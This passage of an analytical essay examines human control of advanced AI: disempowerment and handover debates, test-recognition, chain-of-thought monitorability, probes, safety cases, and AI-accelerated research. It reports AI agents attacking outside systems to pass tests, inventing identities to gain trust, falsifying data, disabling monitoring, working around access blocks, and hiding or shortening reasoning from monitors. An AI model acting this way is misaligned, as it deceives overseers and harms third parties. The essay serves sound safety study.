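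This bias does more harm in the off-switch game than a 10% error rate would suggest, because people make most of their mistakes when the machine is also wrong. Suppose an overseer allows every good action but also 80% of the bad ones. With the original figures, deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = −0.4, which is worse than switching the AI off. The radiologists' task was different, so the 80% is only an illustration. The bias is still a reason to doubt that a person with a stop button is enough, and making overseers aware of it may not remove it.

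Article 14 works best for a system that makes one recommendation at a time, at a speed people can follow. It is harder to apply to a thousand agents that exchange tens of thousands of messages within a few days. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* sets a higher standard for meaningful human control of advanced AI, requiring that people be able to comprehend the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It argues that people could essentially never have this level of control over a superintelligence, partly because control is adversarial and the superintelligence would be a faster and better strategist.

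The five requirements are sensible, but their difficulty depends on what "comprehend" means. The directors of a large company do not understand everything it does, yet they control it, imperfectly, through audits, budgets and the power to dismiss people. People might control AI in a similar way, perhaps with other AI systems doing much of the checking. The adversarial argument also depends on the system and its overseers having different goals. A system that wanted to be corrected would not be an opponent, though people would need a way to distinguish it from one that only appeared to want this.

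### Why obedient systems may not be enough

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system does what its owner asks. The argument starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, unpaid taxes or an army that refuses to fire on a crowd.

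If AI systems can do people's work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less. They may then gradually become less responsive to human interests, even if nobody intends it and no AI disobeys. Similarly, a state funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to its taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues add that people could not count on their influence in one part of society to restore it in another. Wealth buys political influence, governments write the rules of the economy, and culture shapes what voters accept, so a loss of influence in one area can speed up losses elsewhere.

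Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the same process inside a company. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views, he imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its managers and owners have "a powerful incentive to take their hands off the wheel". The advantage need not be large. If two firms start at the same size, and the one that keeps human approval grows by 5% a year while the one without it grows by 10%, the second will be twice as big as the first after about 15 years.

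Competition of this kind would also make any promise to keep AI as a mere tool harder to keep. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that such a design is possible in theory, but expects people to drop human approval as soon as it no longer adds anything. Altman and Brockman similarly argue that even aligned AI could escape control, though their argument relies more on the limits of human understanding.

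The argument has weak points, because people would still own the companies and vote in elections, and loyal AI advisers could warn them about what was happening. Retired people do little paid work in most rich countries, yet politicians court them because they vote. That suggests people can keep political power after their labour stops mattering. But pensioners live among human workers, soldiers and officials who expect to retire themselves, and nobody knows whether voting rights would be as secure without those people. Ownership would not help people who own very little. Kulveit and colleagues have described a plausible mechanism, but no society has yet automated enough of its work to show how strong it is.

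Tests of individual models therefore cannot establish this last kind of control. Someone would also have to monitor how many decisions people still make and whether they could take back the ones they have delegated. According to thezvi, Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems for deception, similarly wants the US government to receive reports on how much of the work inside AI companies has been automated.

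### The handover dispute

Some people think humanity should deliberately give up part of this control. Such a handover would let AI systems make decisions that people can no longer effectively overrule. In October 2026 Ball told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had largely accepted such a future. He called this a "silent consensus" and said people accepted that future because they thought it inevitable rather than good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

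The dispute reached Anthropic on 25 November, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees there had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited a slide from several years earlier, made public in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

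The best argument for handing decisions to AI is that it could save lives. If self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, then insisting on human drivers kills people. Supporters extend this argument to medicine and disaster prevention. Once an AI has been shown to prevent deaths better than any person, they consider it irrational, or even unethical, not to let it decide. This wouldn't require blind trust, because anyone could examine the statistical evidence.

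A good accident record is a reason to delegate driving to AI, but it does not show that the delegation should be permanent. A city that lets self-driving cars onto its streets can ban them again if accidents rise. And when people disagree about the goal, such as how to divide a budget between schools and hospitals, no statistic can prove that an AI's answer is correct.

A bleaker argument for handover comes from an unnamed employee of a large AI lab, quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). He did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. He thought it "still much better" than his greatest fear, "that we might all die". If those are the only two outcomes, he is right. But his conclusion depends on his belief that nobody can stop superintelligence, which is disputed.

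#### Amodei's denial

Amodei replied on the day of the report, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduced. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since antiquity that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks nobody should trade self-determination for efficiency even if the claim were true, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

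He separated this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing software. He expects such automation to save many lives, but would consider limits where AI builds its own successors, where jobs disappear too fast for people to adapt, and where researchers cannot trust an AI's work on alignment. He added that people may want to keep some activities for themselves even if AI does them better.

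Amodei also accused some rival chief executives of using slogans about "human control and agency" to market themselves while selling much the same products. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, noted that these were his most significant public remarks since Anthropic's stock-market listing the week before, so he had a commercial interest too. The accusation has some merit, because all the leading firms are making their models more autonomous. It became less fair to OpenAI five days later, when Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should get ahead of people. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman has also said companies must guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control.

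Amodei's denial left some of his earlier remarks unaddressed. He defended his statement that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons by pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its current models be used for them, so The Straits Times was not quite accurate in observing that he did not address his previous remarks. But he did not discuss a February interview in which he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, or a passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* about an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He had presented that economy as one possibility, with the AI's judgement ultimately derived from human values. Mills also reports his view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse.

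Commentators disagree about whether Amodei's denial was sincere. Mowshowitz, who had called the Axios framing uncharitable, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community favours handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, so the figure is best read as an impression.

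Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound for one car or one drug, but it becomes harder to maintain as the tasks add up. An AI that drafts a government's budget, forecasts its effects and answers the minister's questions about it is only doing tasks, but a minister who cannot check any of them is governing in name only. Someone could therefore sincerely reject handover and still support the steps that lead to it.

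#### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI, and to put this above its other ethical commitments if they conflict. Claude may object, or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong. It may not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. Anthropic reasons that its training is imperfect and may give a model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing.

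Anthropic does not want this priority to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement. This responds directly to the problem in the off-switch game, where an AI stops deferring once it is sure enough of itself. Whether training can produce such a commitment, and whether it would survive in a far more capable model, are empirical questions.

The constitution only partly supports Amodei's denial about handover. Anthropic expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows. It treats granting them irrevocable high-stakes power as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid that step for now where possible, but the constitution does not rule it out forever. A critic such as Williams can regard this as a postponed handover, while a defender can answer that it would be odd for one company to settle the matter for all future generations.

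According to thezvi, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has said he does not share the silent consensus that Mills reported inside the company. This shows at least that not everyone there agrees.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI has sketched how people might stay in charge. In thezvi's summary, people would use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. This plan would spare people from having to match a superintelligence unaided, but they would have to know which systems were aligned. It would also work only with a cap on how fast AI improves, and Barak has no good method for choosing or enforcing one. He expects people to lose control quickly on the present path.

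#### Whether AI should think it has rights

In September 2026 Suleyman criticised another part of Anthropic's approach, a line in Claude's constitution that leaves open whether Claude is conscious or has moral status. He told CNBC that an AI that believed it had rights and deserved concern for its welfare would be "much, much harder" to switch off or control, Financial Express reported.

In its strongest form, the argument is that a system with no stake in its own survival can easily accept shutdown, but a developer who teaches it to see itself as a possible victim may give it such a stake. Users who believe that a system can suffer might also oppose switching it off, even if the system would comply.

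The Hugging Face incident, which Suleyman mentioned in the same interview, is poor evidence for his claim, since the agents were OpenAI's and were trying to pass a test. A statement of uncertainty is different from a claim to rights, and Anthropic combines it with an explicit demand that Claude accept shutdown. If a future system did have interests of its own, training it to deny them would not remove them and might teach it to hide things from its developers. Researchers could test part of Suleyman's claim by training otherwise identical models on different accounts of their own nature and comparing how they respond to shutdown.

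#### Whether the only alternative is not to build

Mowshowitz thinks none of these people has a real plan. Most AI companies and their leaders know that the public does not want a handover, he writes, but they have nothing better to offer, so they talk vaguely about democracy. Every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place".

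A strength of this position is that it accounts for competition. Keeping people in charge of a superintelligence slows a firm or country down, which is a disadvantage for as long as it has rivals. Mowshowitz quotes a similar observation from an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon, that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but for decades the organisations that embraced the coming of powerful AI have been the most successful. If human control requires everyone to resist the temptation of a handoff indefinitely, it may be simpler never to create the systems that cause it.

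However, Mowshowitz's claim is only about the plans he knows, and he says he would welcome a better one. Countries would also face competitive pressure to build superintelligence, and each would have to trust the others to refrain. In his earlier essay on OpenAI, he wrote that coordination on the necessary scale "might be borderline impossible". If governments did manage it, they might also be able to enforce the cap on progress that Barak's plan lacks. Mowshowitz would then need another reason to prefer a ban. The most likely one is that a ban is easier to check, because a violation is more visible than a gradual loss of human influence over systems that everyone is allowed to run.

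## How anyone could show that a model is under control

A rule that permits only controllable AI requires a way to tell whether a model is controllable. Developers rely on four kinds of evidence: how a model behaves in evaluations, what it writes while it reasons, what researchers find inside the network, and what has gone wrong in practice. All four are much better at revealing problems than at ruling them out.

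### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a developer runs a model 3,000 times on tasks designed to elicit attempts to break out of its sandbox, and it makes none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1% and lower when *p* is higher. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For *n* clean runs, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

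| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even these limits are too low unless the runs are independent. For example, 3,000 runs might consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each. They would measure the model's behavior in those 30 scenarios well, but as a sample of everything the model might encounter, they are closer to 30 observations, for which the limit is about 10%. The limits also depend on the grader noticing every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit for 3,000 runs doubles to 0.2%.

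The choice of test scenarios also matters. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

OpenAI obtained a clean record of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trap based on the Hugging Face incident. The testers chose the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the trap in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

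Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warnings that observing no failures in one setting does not establish reliability in others. In another of its tests, when Astra met an obstacle such as an access-denied message during office work, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs. This was much better than Sol's 64%, but nobody could have predicted the 19% from the earlier result of zero.

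### When a model recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations that differed widely from the training tasks and covered more than 180 environments.

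However, the model's written reasoning often included statements that it was probably being tested. The researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely, so they could not rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

Apollo met the same problem when it tested Astra for three days before release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at maximum reasoning effort, Astra mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

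If a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those, only about 1,500 of 3,000 clean runs are informative, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises to 0.2%, which would be tolerable. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and if it recognises all of them, the clean runs are no evidence of how it behaves in use.

One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each continue the conversation from the same point, while another model simulated the tools. When a judge model compared the originals with Astra's versions, it picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without asking,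 and Sol received 73, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is probably the best evidence in the card that Astra behaves better than Sol and isn't just recognizing more tests, though the check only covers awareness that a model puts into words. Astra's rate of 0.063% would still mean about 630 serious cases in a million tasks.

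#### A test that came out the other way

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software outside the challenge. In some cases it first invented identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it made such attacks in 2 of 500 runs.

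The card gives no figure for Sol on this test, so it does not show whether Astra did better or worse than its predecessor. Astra's result is still hard to reconcile with its result on OpenAI's own test. Both tests gave it very difficult hacking tasks and a tempting target outside the assignment, but it attacked that target in about 12% of AISI's runs and in none of OpenAI's. A developer that had run only OpenAI's test would have been far too confident that Astra would stay within its assignment.

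Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test makes it look more dangerous than it is. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. AISI was not reassured by the possibility that Astra knew the targets were fake, because in real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before doing something they weren't permitted to do.

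### Reading a model's written reasoning

A model's actions often don't show its motive. A model that does poor work on a safety project may have made an honest mistake or may be deliberately holding back, and only its reasoning could show which. OpenAI measures monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first model did, and checking those answers against the known truth. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the first model's answer.

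OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary published with Astra, lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the release. Only the full card discusses test recognition. According to the card, monitorability fell mainly because Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more of them are empty or nearly so. When Astra reasons at length, most of the decline disappears, but in some tests it still justified answers influenced by the researchers' hints as if it had reached them independently.

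OpenAI also measured how well models can follow arbitrary instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it in lower case. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one test, Astra was given a factual recall question, which needs little reasoning, and told to think about anything else. It described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning that a task requires as unrelated text, though in some tests it evaded monitors when instructed to.

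That distinction offers less protection as models learn to do more without writing anything down. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI warned that if the trend continues in later models, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour.

OpenAI was confident enough to release Astra because the model did better in alignment tests, but those tests depend partly on monitoring. In the replayed Codex tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, so a model that writes less there could be flagged less often without behaving any better. This could explain some of the improvement but is unlikely to explain all of it, because deleting someone's data is visible in the model's actions, and monitors that saw only actions did better with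 Astra than with Sol.

OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, and said it would give details later. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company built its proposed first capability threshold around monitorability because of the same trend.

### Looking inside the network

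A model still has to compute its answer even when it writes out no reasoning. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accordingly lists "how well we can look inside it" among the things that determine whether people lose control of a model.

As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these while a model answers honestly and while it answers dishonestly, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two patterns apart. They can also suppress a pattern and see what changes. In 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing patterns linked to recognising tests made the model misbehave more often in some tests. Such an experiment can help show whether good behaviour depends on the model's belief that someone is watching, which researchers cannot learn by counting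 the runs in which it behaved well.

A probe can only find what its makers trained it to find. They need examples of the behaviour, and their examples of something like a secret plan against the developers are mostly staged. If the probe finds nothing, there may be no plan, or a real plan may look different inside the network from the staged ones.

When misbehaviour is rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false, and the same is true of monitors that read text. Suppose that a probe catches 99% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 630 runs in a million are bad, it will catch about 624 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms will be real. A developer could still use the alarms to decide which runs a person should look at first, but could not treat each one as proof of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI listed activation monitoring among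 the alternatives it was investigating.

### What incident records add

Incidents in ordinary use avoid one weakness of tests, which is that tests are staged. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and later restored limited access with closer monitoring.

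An incident proves that something can happen but rarely shows how often, because that requires counting all the runs and the failures nobody noticed. A short list of incidents may simply reflect poor detection. OpenAI's list, for example, would have omitted the July attack if Hugging Face had not discovered it. A developer may also train the next model on past incidents and remove the known symptom without fixing its cause. OpenAI tried to avoid this by not building training tasks that imitated its Astra trap.

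### How a safety case is built

A safety case combines such evidence into one argument, which must show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The context matters because a model that is safe in a sealed laboratory may be unsafe with access to a bank's computers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability and are harder to make safety arguments about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

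A simple safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the run poses no unacceptable risk of an attack on outside systems. Three further claims could support it, and OpenAI's guidelines, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, suggest evidence for each:

- **The model is unlikely to attempt an attack.** Developers check that training does not reward cheating. They also track how often the model recognises tests, and set levels at which that recognition blocks further work.
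- **It could not get out if it tried.** Teams use versions of the model itself to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach, and then close the gaps they find.
- **Someone would stop it in time.** Live monitoring alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically, while storage that nobody can overwrite preserves the agents' transcripts.

OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see the chain of thought during training. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly, which would undermine the evidence for the last claim.

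Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance that the model attempts an attack, a 1% chance that an attempt escapes the sandbox, and a 10% chance that monitoring misses it. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 100,000, but only if the three events are independent. They might not be, because a capable model might attack only when it had found a hole in the sandbox and expected the monitor to miss it. In the worst case, the three events overlap as much as possible and the risk is 1%, a thousand times higher. The argument that the model is under control therefore depends heavily on independence, which can't be checked by testing each safeguard separately.

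#### Where the argument can fail

A safety case can also leave out part of a model's development or use. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but, according to The Indian Express, not internal or external deployment. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, so a document limited to training might not have covered it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees and before it reaches customers. It also reported that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

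People can write a flawless-looking case for something they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway. A developer with thousands of clean test runs could easily make the same mistake.

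OpenAI proposes that several senior leaders review each safety case and that any one of them be able to veto the training run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. It also wants the performance reviews of managers who run the training to hold them accountable for the safety case. This makes it harder to ignore one worried person. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. To find out what the safety case omits, outsiders would need their own access, like that given to embedded evaluators.

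### How much proof is enough

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. This standard is lower than certainty, which testing can't provide because the 3/*n* limit on the failure rate shrinks with each clean run but never reaches zero. A rule that required certainty would therefore amount to a ban. Even to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a billion fails, a developer would need three billion clean runs, and the model would have to not detect that any of them was a test.

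Some supporters of the control condition would accept that, at least for superintelligence. Developers have tended to use a much easier standard. OpenAI justified releasing Astra largely on the grounds that it behaved better than Sol in most of the company's tests. Such a comparison is easier to establish than an absolute claim, but Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, so behaving better than Sol is a low standard. Comparing failure rates also ignores how much harm each failure can do. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected harm is five times greater. This is a concern with Astra because it is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of hacking ability.

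An absolute limit on risk would avoid this, though somebody would have to justify the number. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found that AI companies' early safety policies set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. OpenAI now wants international standards to include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Common definitions would stop each firm from choosing tests that make its own model look safe, but they would not determine how much risk is acceptable.

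Evidence can justify stopping a model even when it is far too weak to prove one safe. A model that recognises tests usually has little to gain by failing them, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it misled users about its actions more often than its predecessor and went ahead without permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praised the decision but doubted that even OpenAI's full plan for safety cases would be sufficient, though he thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

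At a minimum, developers should state in advance which results would stop them, so that they cannot reinterpret a bad result when a launch date is near. Beyond that, the proof required should depend on what people could still undo. For a training run in a sealed system that staff can shut down, a failure rate that testers can measure may be enough. But for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, tests of today's model are weak evidence, because its successors do not exist yet and people would not be the ones designing them. OpenAI says that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". Since no one knows how to show that today, the company is in effect supporting a ban on that one activity for now.

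## How deliberate pacing would work

No AI system can yet design and train its successor without people. Supporters of pacing want to extend this period so that safety research can catch up while people still do much of the work.

### Why Amodei wants an extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

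The incident only partly supports this forecast. OpenAI's agents did coordinate an attack on outsiders, but they did so to get a passing score, and Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is his own guess at how soon such agents could do much more.

He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants firms to run their operations more carefully, study the inside of their models and test them for longer. Other people could also use the time, for example to improve security around biological laboratories, which the economics newsletter Noahpinion mentions.

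Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research, since nobody could have learned from those models what the Hugging Face incident revealed. But the signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted shared safety protocols and outside audits, and developers could have worked on those without better models.

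Pacing, as he describes it, does not halt training or technical progress. It would leave existing products alone. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that even if firms stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using today's models and finding new uses for them.

In his second essay, Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would be useful because the first reason applies only to a pause that rivals could ignore, while the other two would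 apply even to a worldwide one.

The same commentator found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would notice if it couldn't. Pacing depends on that belief more than on anything else in the plan. An extra two years are valuable if two years of work can solve the safety problems.

### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean two different things, which makes the evidence look more contradictory than it is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the term for an AI system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously, and the company wrote, "We are not there yet." Amodei's September essay used it for a weaker process, AI helping people build the next model, and he wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry.

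The weaker process has grown. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures. The figures are also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. It would go faster if Claude also helped people with their share.

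Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold acceleration at that point. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks of research at Anthropic, using an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card because METR had access to unreleased models. The interval includes values well below two, so METR's result does not flatly contradict Anthropic's finding.

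Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though METR stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Taken literally, the figure implies that AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

#### How far to trust the estimate

METR has been sceptical of evidence of this kind. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In November, METR also gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

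The main estimate also has weaknesses, most of which METR pointed out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

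Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the further objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration. Both could be right if much of the extra computing power went into experiments.

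Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Faster progress is therefore weak evidence of self-improvement unless someone has investigated inside the company, as METR did.

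#### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

Even a reliable doubling would not show that progress is about to run away. That depends on whether each new model speeds up research by a larger factor than the work needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose the first model takes six months to develop, and each model doubles the speed of research. If every improvement needs the same amount of work, the second model takes three months and the third takes six weeks. If each improvement needs two and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes seven and a half months and the third more than nine, so progress slows even though each model speeds up research.

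Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of this feedback in July 2026. METR, summarizing their note, says the open question is whether the effects could be strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". In its November investigation, METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. According to McCandlish's summary, which ETV Bharat reproduced, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could speed up further by default.

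Some people see no need to act on this. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Scientific American quotes an academic, Giansiracusa, who expects AI simply to keep progressing: "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't."

Zuckerberg's example shows that a firm can hold back a risky product without a common rule. But a delayed release does not stop the firm from using the model in its own research, which is where the speed-up comes from. Giansiracusa's uncertainty is reasonable, but it does not justify doing nothing. According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The uncertainty is a reason to adopt a rule that imposes little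 burden if self-improvement turns out to be weak and slows it down if it is strong.

### Waiting periods

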